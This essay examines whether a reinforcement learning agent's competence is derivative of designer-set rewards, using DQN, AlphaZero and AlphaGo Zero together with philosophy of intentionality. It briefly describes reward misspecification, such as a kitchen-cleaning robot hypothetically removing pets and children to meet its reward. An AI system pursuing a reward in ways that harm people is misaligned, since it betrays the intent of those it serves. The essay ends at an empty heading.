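# Whether the competence of reinforcement learning agents depends on rewards set by others

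## How reinforcement learning agents learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trying actions and receiving a number, called the *reward signal*, after each one. The learning procedure adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. Such agents have beaten champion programs at chess and shogi and have learned dozens of video games from the images on the screen. People usually decide what earns reward, such as scoring a point or winning a game. This has led to a dispute over the agent's *competence*, which is its ability to succeed reliably, by some standard, across varied circumstances and not by luck. Critics hold that a skill learned under somebody else's standard of success is in some sense derivative, while others reply that it is as real as any skill. Both sides make claims about what reward does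 in learning, so this section explains how it works.

### States, actions and rewards

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the *Introduction* to the field's best-known textbook, identify trial and error and delayed reward as the two distinguishing features of reinforcement learning. They lay out the formal setting in a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step *t*, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state $S_t$, and picks an action $A_t$. One step later, the environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns a numerical reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats. The *reward function* is the rule that determines the reward in each situation.

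In one of their examples, a robot collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back and recharge. The robot gets a reward of +1 for each can, −3 if its battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it, and 0 for most other steps.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. "Search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the can robot. A good policy has to maximise more than the next reward. The quantity that matters is the *return*, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

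$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes at the next step, 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. Many tasks consist of episodes, such as single games, and each episode ends in a *terminal state*, after which no more reward comes.

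The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from there onward:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Strictly speaking $v_\pi$ is a fact about the policy and the environment together. The agent has only an estimate of it, *V*, and "value function" will mean that estimate from here on. (An agent can also keep an estimate for each action in each state, usually written *Q*.)

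An action can have a high value without being rewarding in itself. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide to the field for philosophers of mind, Haas gives the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding them has a high value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because without rewards there would be nothing for values to predict. They add that the agent nevertheless chooses its actions by value, and that values are much harder to get than rewards, since the agent must estimate them repeatedly from its own experience.

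A reinforcement learning agent gets a score for what it did but isn't told what would have been better, and its actions also affect which situation it meets next. In supervised learning, by contrast, every training example carries a label with the correct output. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) makes this comparison using AlexNet, an image classifier that predicted which of 1,000 categories a picture belonged to and then received the correct one.

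### How credit travels back from the end

When reward comes only at the end of a long episode, the agent has to work out which earlier situations led to it. Agents usually do this by *temporal-difference learning*, which uses each new prediction to correct the one before it. Sutton (1988) traced the method's earliest use to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959. The program compared its evaluations of two successive positions and used the difference to revise the earlier evaluation. Haas illustrates the method with Sutton's example of a weather forecast. If Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, the method lowers Monday's prediction on Tuesday, without waiting to see whether it rains on Saturday.

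The simplest version of the rule, from Sutton and Barto's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, makes this correction after every step:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,]$$

The term in brackets, the *temporal-difference error*, is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of this error the agent corrects in each update.

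In a simple example, three states, A, B and C, lie in a row, with a terminal state after C. The agent always moves one place to the right. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the terminal state and 0 for every other step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent starts all values at 0 and updates them in the order it visits the states.

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
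| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After episode 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| In the limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first episode, the steps from A to B and from B to C change no values, because they bring no reward and all three states start at 0. Only the last step produces an error, of 1, and V(C) rises by half of that, to 0.5. In the second episode, the step from B to C still brings no reward, but V(C) is now 0.5, so the error at B is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and V(B) rises to 0.225. In the third episode, the error at A is 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.20, and V(A) rises to about 0.10. Credit has moved back one state per episode, and A now has a positive value although no reward has ever directly followed it.

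The Monte Carlo method instead waits for the end of the episode and moves the estimate for every state towards the return that followed it. It would be quicker in this chain, where A would reach 0.405 after a single episode. Sutton argued that temporal-difference methods converge faster and predict better, but that advantage depends on a more complex environment than three states in a row. One of the textbook's exercises suggests the example of someone who moves to a new office but joins the same highway home. They already have good estimates of the travel time from the highway onward, and can use them to correct the estimate for the new office before getting home.

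Two features of the table matter for the dispute about competence. The learning rule computes the values 0.81 and 0.9 from experience of the chain, without anyone entering them. But these values depend entirely on the reward. If the final reward were changed from 1 to −1, every number in the table would change sign, and an agent that could choose its actions would learn to avoid the state it had previously learned to reach.

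### Two agents and their rewards

The chain has no decisions in it. To act well an agent needs values for actions, and that is what DQN, the "Deep Q-Network", learns. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. Its input is the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its output is one estimated value for each action the game allows. The reward is the change in the game score. After each step the method nudges the estimate for the action just taken towards

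$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation, or towards *r* alone if the game has ended. This is the rule from the chain, applied to actions. As Butlin points out, it can lead the agent to prefer an action that brings less reward now, if that action opens the way to more later. It needs to do so, because many thousands of steps may pass between an action and the points it earns. DQN outplayed earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human on three.

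The only change Mnih and colleagues made to the reward during training was to turn every positive reward into +1 and every negative one into −1. Scores vary widely between games, and this change let them use the same learning rate for all of them. They evaluated the agent on the unmodified games. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that this "clipping" makes a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000 indistinguishable to the agent.

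AlphaZero, the second example, gets far less feedback. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with a separate training run for each game. At the end of each game it receives a single score of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. In chess, captures, threats and control of the centre earn nothing.

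A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result. Before each move, a search uses both to explore possible continuations, 800 of them per move during training. Training then shifts *v* for every position in the game towards the actual result *z*, and shifts the move probabilities towards the moves that the search favoured. Every position therefore gets the final result as its target at once, as in Monte Carlo methods, rather than credit passing back state by state as in the chain. The outcome of the game affects the move probabilities only indirectly, through the value estimates that guide the search.

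### Where the agent ends

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and sensors are part of the environment rather than the agent, and so are an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. Natural and artificial learners presumably compute reward inside their own bodies, but it too counts as part of the environment because the reward computation defines the task. An agent that could change that computation at will could give itself the maximum reward and would have nothing left to learn.

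The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control and doesn't restrict what it can know. A person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. Similarly, AlphaZero's search has the complete rules of the game and uses them to score any imagined continuation that reaches the end, so it has full access to the reward function but still has to find the moves.

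Calling a reward "external", then, means only that the agent does not control it, and it does not follow that somebody else does. Haas notes that in machine learning the researcher designs the reward to communicate what the agent should achieve, whereas the origin of animals' rewards is an open puzzle. By Sutton and Barto's rule both rewards are equally external, and so is one that a program computes from its own prediction errors. Every reinforcement learning agent's reward comes from outside it, more or less by definition. Anyone who argues that the agent's competence belongs to its designers must therefore also show that people chose the reward function and that this matters.

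Sutton and Barto allow the boundary between agent and environment to be drawn in different places for different purposes. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, pointed out that the same problem therefore has different value functions depending on whether a pre-processing step counts as part of the agent or the environment. For example, if DQN's reward clipping is part of the environment, the environment sends a reward of 1 for a 1,000-point target, whereas if clipping is part of the agent, the environment sends 1,000 and the agent reduces it to 1. The program and its play are identical in both cases. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the boundary among the field's open questions and criticize the field for having a standard mathematical model of the environment but none of the agent. Engineers choose the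 boundary partly for convenience, so it would be unwise to base much of an argument on its location.

### Signal, function, purpose and goal

People who argue about "the reward" may have any of four things in mind, and a good deal of the dispute turns on which.

A reward signal is a number the agent receives at a particular moment, such as a +1 that DQN receives during a game. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. DQN's reward function clips the change in score, keeping only its sign. A learner like DQN receives the numbers but not the rule, and more than one rule may fit all the numbers it has received so far. For example, if an agent has only ever hit one-point targets, its rewards would have been the same with or without clipping.

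Designers also have their own purpose, which they can fail to express in the reward function. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might find a way to take them even if it loses the game. In a subtler example from one of their exercises, a designer gives a maze-running robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, applies no discount, and finds that it gets no better at escaping. The return is 1 whether the escape takes ten steps or ten thousand, so nothing in the reward favours the faster route. A reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze would have favoured it.

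A reward function can also differ from its designers' purpose when they have made no mistake. Mnih and colleagues wanted a single agent that could learn as many of the games as possible. They clipped the rewards so that they could use the same training settings for every game, but acknowledged that this might hurt the agent's performance. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, optimising the clipped reward is not the same as optimising the score. AlphaZero's rewards departed slightly from the rules of chess, because Silver and colleagues stopped games that exceeded a maximum number of moves and scored them as draws.

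Changing the reward function can change how an agent plays. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) compared a later version of DQN trained on clipped rewards, which leave out the size of each reward, with one that learned from the full range of scores. In one game the clipped agent, unlike the other, shot at anything that moved and ignored the mothership. This safer style earned more points in the long run. Across 57 games, though, the unclipped agent did at least as well on 32, with a median advantage of only 0.4% and a mean advantage of 34%. The designers wanted good play from both agents. The difference in style came from the reward function, and clipping sometimes led to better play.

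Sutton and Barto define an agent's goal as maximising reward. That definition suits a textbook on algorithms, but it leaves open what a trained agent's behaviour aims at, if anything. A trained policy can run without a reward signal. DQN, for example, will play exactly as before if one switches off the reward signal and the updates. Any goal it has then must be in the trained network, and one cannot identify that goal from the reward function alone.

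## The argument that their competence is derivative

A trained DQN no longer needs a reward signal to play, so whatever skill it has must lie in its network. Most critics accept this but object that the skill is in some way borrowed from the people who chose the reward. Judging that objection requires a clearer definition of competence.

### Competence, luck and understanding

Competence requires reliable success, so a single good performance doesn't establish it. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, asks how one would tell whether a soldier who hits the bull's eye was lucky or skilled. If he has the skill, he can get on or near the bull's eye again when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. A skill is a disposition, which is a fact about what someone would do in many situations. Brittleness is a disposition too, since a glass is brittle even if nobody ever drops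 it.

A bad player can also do better than a good one. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". In the first twelve rounds, the player wins the note by saying "yes". By the thirteenth, any sensible player says "yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player not clever enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. He did better in this game, but nobody would expect him to do better in the next one.

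Competence also doesn't require understanding. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) gives the example of a cuckoo chick that pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. The chick gets more food this way but has no idea why the routine works. Dennett makes the same point about arithmetic. Before computing machines, people did scientific calculations by hand, and many of them had mathematics degrees, but Alan Turing saw that the job didn't require their knowledge of what arithmetic is. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension", though he thinks comprehension comes in degrees and gets harder to deny altogether as competence grows.

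John Searle drew a different conclusion from a similar case, the Chinese Room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and produces good answers in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* explains that Searle was attacking Turing's proposal to count a machine as intelligent if its conversation passes for a human's. Searle and Dennett agree that a system can perform well without understanding what it does, but they disagree about whether enough competence could ever amount to understanding.

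Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers cannot act, because action requires intentions, intentions require a first-person perspective, and no machine can have one. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, replies that this standard is too demanding even for people, since a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds. Baker's argument is about consciousness and doesn't depend on rewards, so if it works, it rules out agency even for a machine that chose its own reward.

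Ryle did not think reliability was enough to make a performance intelligent. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but he observes that people reserve the word "intelligent" for "the persons responsible for their performances". His reason has little to do with who trained the seal, although the remark sounds like an early version of the complaint about reinforcement learning. Ryle thought an intelligent performer applies standards as well as meeting them, correcting lapses and building on successes, so that each performance is modified by the ones before. What separates sensible operations from silly ones, he says, is "not their parentage but their procedure". He was arguing against the theory that an act inherits its intelligence from an earlier act of planning. He was not writing about designers, but it is natural to extend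 his remark to them.

Ryle describes a boy who learns chess without hearing the rules, by watching others play and noticing which of his own moves they accept or reject. This is quite close to learning from reward. By Ryle's test, DQN does better than the clock during training, because what happens in one game changes how it plays the next. With its updates switched off, it looks more like the seal, even if it plays equally well. Competence is therefore a weaker notion than Ryle's intelligence, and an agent can have it after it has stopped learning.

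### A definition of intelligence with an outside standard

Legg and Hutter make reward part of the definition of intelligence itself. From a collection of psychologists' definitions they extract a common core: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The agent then needs some way to know its goal. They don't want to assume that it understands language, and building in the goal would limit each agent to one. Their solution comes from animal testing, where the experimenter can't explain the task to a rat and rewards the right behaviour instead. The environment sends the agent a reward, and the agent's goal is to get as much of it as possible. The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

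$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. The sum runs over *E*, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

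Agents score higher on this measure if they do well at a wide range of tasks. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess. An agent can therefore be very good at one game and have very little intelligence in this sense.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says the formula's major downside is that nobody can apply it directly to real agents, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that *K* is not computable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet the score depends almost entirely on the few that don't. It also objects that *K*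 varies with the "reference machine", roughly the programming language used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter answer that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But 20 extra bits would cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, so even a modest change could affect the score considerably. Somebody has to choose the reference machine, and that choice is another standard set from outside the agent.

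Legg and Hutter write that the environment "implicitly" defines the goal, since it determines when rewards arrive. Their formula therefore measures every agent, including a human being, against an external standard, so an external reward can't count against an agent's intelligence. Critics can fairly reply that this follows from the decision to build a measuring instrument. A school exam measures how well pupils do what the examiners ask, but it would be odd to conclude that pupils have no other aims. Legg and Hutter themselves allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", although nobody could observe its intelligence.

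### The main argument

The suspicion that machines only work on other people's problems is much older than reinforcement learning. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1887 that a reasoning machine has no originality or initiative and "cannot find its own problems". Berkich describes a modern version, in which a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even if its behaviour sometimes surprises the designer. Applied to reinforcement learning, this suspicion becomes an argument with four premises.

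1. Competence is reliable success by some standard.
2. In a reinforcement learning agent, the reward function fixes that standard.
3. Something outside the agent specifies the reward function.
4. If something outside an agent specifies the standard of its competence, that competence is derivative.

Therefore, the competence of a reinforcement learning agent is derivative.

The first premise follows from the definition of competence. The second is roughly right for AlphaZero, whose reward depends on winning, because people also judge success at chess by winning. It fits DQN less well, because Mnih and colleagues trained DQN to pursue clipped rewards but judged its success by the unmodified game score.

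The third premise is trivially true if "outside" is used in Sutton and Barto's sense, because they place reward outside every agent, including animals. For the argument to single out machines, "outside" has to mean that other people specify the reward function. The fourth premise then has to supply the reason this matters, and that reason depends on what "derivative" means.

### Original and derived intentionality

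Philosophers have a model for this kind of derivativeness in the theory of meaning. They call aboutness *intentionality*. A belief about icebergs has it but an iceberg doesn't, as Dennett and Haugeland explain in *Intentionality* (1987). A shopping list has *derived* intentionality. The word "milk" on it stands for milk because the shopper uses it that way, and the same ink marks made by accident would stand for nothing. A map likewise represents a coastline because people make and read it as a map. According to those who draw the distinction, the shopper's thought of milk has *original* intentionality, meaning that it doesn't get its meaning from anyone else's use of it.

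Searle applied the distinction to computers. According to Nanay's (2006) summary in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, Searle argued that human intentionality is intrinsic, while a computer's is parasitic on the programmer's.

John Haugeland gives the example of an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only because people designed it for their own use. If someone put its contents into a computer that answers typed questions, the system would still be a tool, though a naive user might think there was a mind at the other end. Its only goal would be the "artificial and derived" one of answering correctly. A chess computer has a somewhat less slavish goal, to beat its human opponent. Some of its internal states represent the position on the board, but on this view they too have only derived intentionality.

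Dennett uses a vending machine that accepts US quarters to show how far a machine's mistakes can depend on its users. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were struck from the same stock as US quarters and trigger it in the same way. Accepting a quarter-balboa was an error in the United States, where the coin was a slug, but is correct in Panama, where the US quarter is now the slug. The machine works as it did before, but people want it to detect a different coin.

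A learning agent's standard affects what happens inside it, unlike the vending machine's, which exists only in its owners' plans. In the three-state chain, changing the final reward from 1 to −1 would have changed every value that the agent learned. This makes the vending machine an imperfect model for the agent's values, though it doesn't prove that those values are about anything in their own right. Nanay observes that some of the more successful AI systems acquire impressive capacities without drawing on built-in routines, and he thinks this makes it more promising to deny that a computer's intentionality is derived.

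Dennett argued that human intentionality is derived too, so that a shopping list in the head has the same status as one on paper. Nanay disputes his argument, but notes that a system's intentionality is derived only if something external at least partly explains it, and that this condition isn't sufficient. The same is true of skill, since teaching partly explains every pupil's skill at arithmetic, and it would be strange to call all of that skill derivative for that reason.

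### Four readings of "derivative"

A pocket calculator's competence is derivative in at least four senses. On the *standard reading*, its makers and users decide which answers count as right. On the *credit reading*, it owes its skill to the engineers' knowledge and work. On the *content reading*, modelled on derived intentionality, its states stand for numbers only because people interpret them that way. On the *stake reading*, a wrong answer makes no difference to the calculator itself. All four hold for most familiar machines, so they are easy to confuse, but each can hold without the others.

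Suppose a chess club hires a coach and tells her that success means raising the ratings of its junior players. She had already acquired her skill through years of playing and teaching before the club hired her. Her thoughts about a pupil's weak endgame don't depend on the club for their meaning, and she has her own stake in succeeding, because she loses her job if she fails. Her competence is derivative only in the sense that someone else set the standard for it.

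Only the credit reading applies to someone who cooks an excellent curry for herself from a famous chef's recipe. She decides what counts as good, knows what the ingredients are, and will eat the result, but most of the credit for the dish still belongs to the chef.

A clean case for the content reading is harder to find. An old oak has narrow rings from years of drought. Nobody set the oak the task of surviving the drought or gave it the ability to do so, and it would have died if it had failed. Yet one could say that the rings record a drought only because botanists read them that way. Some philosophers would reply that the rings carry information whether or not anyone looks. If so, the oak is a poor example, but what makes a state be about something would still be a separate question from who set the standard or did the work.

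An example for the stake reading is a birdwatcher who recognises a warbler by its song while thinking about something else. She taught herself the songs, nobody asked her to identify this one, and her thought that it is a warbler is about the bird. Nothing changes for her if she gets it wrong. Critics of machines usually make the stronger claim that *no* success or failure could ever matter to the machine. No human example is quite like that, because a person who doesn't care about one warbler cares about other things.

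A guide dog is an especially relevant comparison for reinforcement learning because its competence is derivative on some readings and not on others. Its trainers decide what counts as guiding well, and they deserve a large share of the credit. But the dog can see a kerb without anyone interpreting its perceptions, and both food and traffic matter to it. Berkich quotes a later book in which Baker describes a dog that buries a bone and digs it up again. She holds that the dog reasons from its own point of view, although it has no concept of itself. So an animal can learn to meet somebody else's standard and still have perceptions and interests of its own. The critic can't object to AlphaZero simply because people chose what to reward, since that is equally true of the dog.

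### Where the argument can fail

The argument is valid if "derivative" has the same meaning in the fourth premise and in the conclusion. On the standard reading, the fourth premise is true almost by definition. The conclusion is then true but rather modest. It means only that people other than the agent decided what counts as success. Other people also decided what counts as success for the hired coach, and no one infers from this that she can't really coach.

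On the other three readings, the conclusion would be more damaging, but the fourth premise is false as it stands. The coach is a counterexample to it on all three. Her employer set the standard, but the skill is hers, her thoughts have their own content, and she has something to lose. Similarly, a donor who offers a prize for a mathematical proof decides what counts as success but earns no credit for the proof.

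A critic could answer that the coach already had aims of her own and took the job because of them. The critic could then limit the fourth premise to agents that get *all* their standards from outside, which is more plausible. But the argument would then need a further premise, that reinforcement learning agents have no standards of their own, and the fact that someone else wrote the reward function isn't enough to establish that.

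The argument looks stronger than it is when a critic defends the fourth premise as a claim about the standard but then reads the conclusion in one of the other senses. Something similar happens in the encyclopedia example, which moves within a few sentences from a claim about content, that the system's meaning is a by-product of human practices, to a claim about the standard, that the system has no goals of its own. Dennett, who reports this line of thought in order to oppose it, calls it a "persuasive theme" and says it is not really an argument.

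Replies to the main argument dispute different premises. Some researchers deny the second premise, arguing that what a trained agent pursues may differ from the reward that trained it. Agents that generate or learn their own rewards give reason to doubt the third premise.

Most of the other replies concern the fourth premise. On the credit reading, the question is how much of the skill came from the designers and how much the agent learned by playing. On the content reading, the main reply is that learning can give an agent's internal states functions, and so something to be right or wrong about. The comparison with evolution threatens the premise on several readings, because natural selection shaped human standards too, and few people want to call all human competence derivative. It can also help the critic on the stake reading, since living things die if they fail often enough and a chess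 program doesn't. Other philosophers grant the conclusion on the standard reading, but reply that an agent can be fully skilled in pursuing ends that others have set.

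## What the designers supply

On the credit reading, a trained agent owes its skill to its designers' knowledge and work. One can test this by listing everything people put into a particular agent. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go, is a good example because its makers at DeepMind tried to exclude human knowledge and published a list of what remained.

### The inputs to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero was AlphaZero's immediate predecessor and learned from self-play in nearly the same way. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the first training run began with random play and lasted about three days. The program played 4.9 million games during the run, using 1,600 simulations to choose each move, and updated its network on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo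 that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

People supplied the following:

| Input | What it was in AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|
| Reward function | +1 or −1 at the end of each game |
| Rules | The legal moves in any position, the position each move leads to, and how to score a finished game |
| Architecture | A network laid out to fit the 19 × 19 board, with a design taken from image recognition |
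| Search | A procedure for exploring continuations before each move |
| Training schedule | Learning rates, the noise that makes the program try unusual moves, and test matches that decide when a new network replaces the old one |

The designers also used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the value of a Go position, so each position could stand for eight.

Some of these inputs made a large difference. To measure the effect of the architecture, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of games. A newer layer design added over 600 points on the Elo rating scale, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. A player rated 600 points higher wins about 97% of games. Because the training games were identical, the gap came from the engineers' design choices.

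AlphaGo Zero's strength depended heavily on a search procedure that programmers wrote and the system did not learn. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached a rating of 5,185 with the search. When it skipped the search and played the move its network rated most probable, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015.

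But the search, the rules, the reward function and the architecture were all in place at the start of training, when AlphaGo Zero played at random, so none of them accounts for the difference between that player and the one that won 100 games to 0. Human knowledge of Go does not account for it either. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on the games of human experts. It predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero also came to prefer some corner sequences that no human player had known. The designers' knowledge of learning and search was indispensable, but they could not have given the program these sequences.

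### How much information a win carries

Of all these inputs, the main argument concerns only the reward function. One can put a limit on how much that contributed. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a player has probability *p* of winning, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.47 when *p* is 0.9. The results of 4.9 million games therefore carried at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes, which is less than a typical photograph from a phone. The program also trained on the move probabilities from its search, which contain many more numbers, but it computed those itself from its network and the rules.

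People supplied even less than 0.6 megabytes. The rules and the list of moves determine who won a finished game, so recording the winner adds no information. (The program resigned hopeless games to save time, but it based this on its own evaluations.) The designers wrote one scoring rule, a few lines long, and a computer applied it millions of times. Under this rule, each player counts their stones and the empty points that only their stones enclose, White gets a fixed bonus for moving second, and the higher total wins.

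Although the reward function contributed very little information, it set the goal of all the learning, so bits are a poor measure of its importance. Swapping +1 and −1 would have changed a single bit and produced a program that was extremely good at losing.

A critic can also argue the reverse, that the designers supplied the whole skill in a very compressed form. The rules of Go determine the result of every possible game, so they also determine the best move in every position. A computer produced the trained network from only the designers' code and some random numbers.

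It is true that the rules imply optimal play, much as axioms imply a theorem. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, make the same observation about arithmetic. If a problem *X* has exactly one answer *Y*, then

$$H(Y \mid X) = 0$$

so in the technical sense the question already contains all the information in the answer. A pupil may still be unable to work it out. What varies, in their terms, is "computational accessibility", which is how far a given system can actually extract the answer. In Go the gap is enormous. Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which allows about 10<sup>172</sup> arrangements of the board, and nobody could find the best moves by working through them.

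Whether someone who supplies information also supplies what it implies seems to depend on how much work it takes to derive the implications. Someone who sends a friend a coded message with its key has supplied the message, because decoding it is routine. But Euclid did not supply every theorem that later geometers proved from his axioms. DeepMind's position was closer to Euclid's, since its engineers could not have found any of the moves that made the program famous just by reading the rules.

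The critic can still fairly reply that the engineers also wrote the procedure that did the remaining work. A programmer who writes code to compute the digits of π deserves credit for the trillionth digit, even if she doesn't know what it is. The cases differ because she knows a method for getting the digits, while DeepMind's engineers knew a method for finding a method. But their method worked, and in that sense they deserve credit too. That credit is for the learning procedure, though, and they would deserve just as much of it if the program had somehow chosen its own reward.

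Success in Go can also be defined unusually briefly. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton conjectured that maximising reward could give rise to intelligence in general. They suggested that a robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen clean would need to develop perception, memory and even the social skill to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022) answers in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could also get rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. To prevent this, people would have to build in constraints and revise them if the family got a parakeet. They would also have to decide what the robot should do first when it was short of time. Designers could write all this into the reward function, but it would then contain a great deal of human knowledge. How much they supply through the reward thus depends on the task, and board games are close to the minimum.

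### Built-in structure and bought skill

DeepMind said that AlphaGo Zero had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought this badly overstated. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats cognition as a function of four variables:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be very small. AlphaGo Zero is far from this. Its programmers built in tree search, the rules, the structure of the board and convolutional layers, which let a network recognise the same pattern wherever it occurs. They dropped rotations and reflections for chess, where using them would have done harm, and Marcus considers this another choice that depended on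 human knowledge. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to the earlier version, was a co-author of the AlphaGo Zero paper.

Marcus points out that DQN was nearer to a blank slate. It had no rules, no tree search, no tricks with symmetry, and no description of the game beyond the pixels, the score and the available controls. He assumes that DQN could not have learned Go as well as AlphaGo Zero did, and infers that AlphaGo Zero's strength comes partly from its extra structure. He suspects that DeepMind tried to train DQN on Go and failed, but he has no evidence. The Elo comparisons support his conclusion more directly.

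He also observes that a human player can cope with a board of a different size, or try to lose on purpose, whereas AlphaGo Zero might have to learn again from scratch. If competence means reliable success across varied circumstances, AlphaGo Zero's competence covers only the variation within one game on one size of board.

This is strong evidence that the program did not start as a blank slate, but weaker evidence that it lacks a skill of its own, which Marcus was not claiming. He holds that human infants are born with a lot of machinery for tracking objects and learning language, and he cites the No Free Lunch theorem to show that no learner can begin with nothing. If any built-in structure were enough to make competence derivative, every learner's competence would be derivative, so the critic has to say how much structure it takes.

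In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that an engineer can achieve almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying either prior knowledge or unlimited training data. Skill alone is therefore a bad guide to intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into new skills. A hand-coded chess program may play very well, but the intelligence lies in the process that produced it, in this case the programmer's thinking.

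By this standard AlphaGo Zero needed a great deal of practice to acquire its skill. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games, and the program played 27 times as many in its first run. Chollet's argument is a good reason not to call the program a genius, but not a reason to deny that it can play. A pupil who needs twenty years of lessons to learn the violin has still learned it, and the amount of practice AlphaGo Zero needed likewise doesn't settle who has the skill.

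If the intelligence lies in the process, it matters who designed the process. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, notes that designing a learning agent is an intellectual task that *Reward is enough* did not discuss. An agent that has learned chess has not learned to build something that can learn chess. Alexander adds that a trained model that can no longer receive rewards is strictly a product of the agent, not the agent itself. AlphaGo Zero's engineers had an ability that it lacked. The inventors of a new method of teaching the violin also have an ability that their pupils lack, but nobody gives them all the credit for their pupils' playing.

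### When the reward is random

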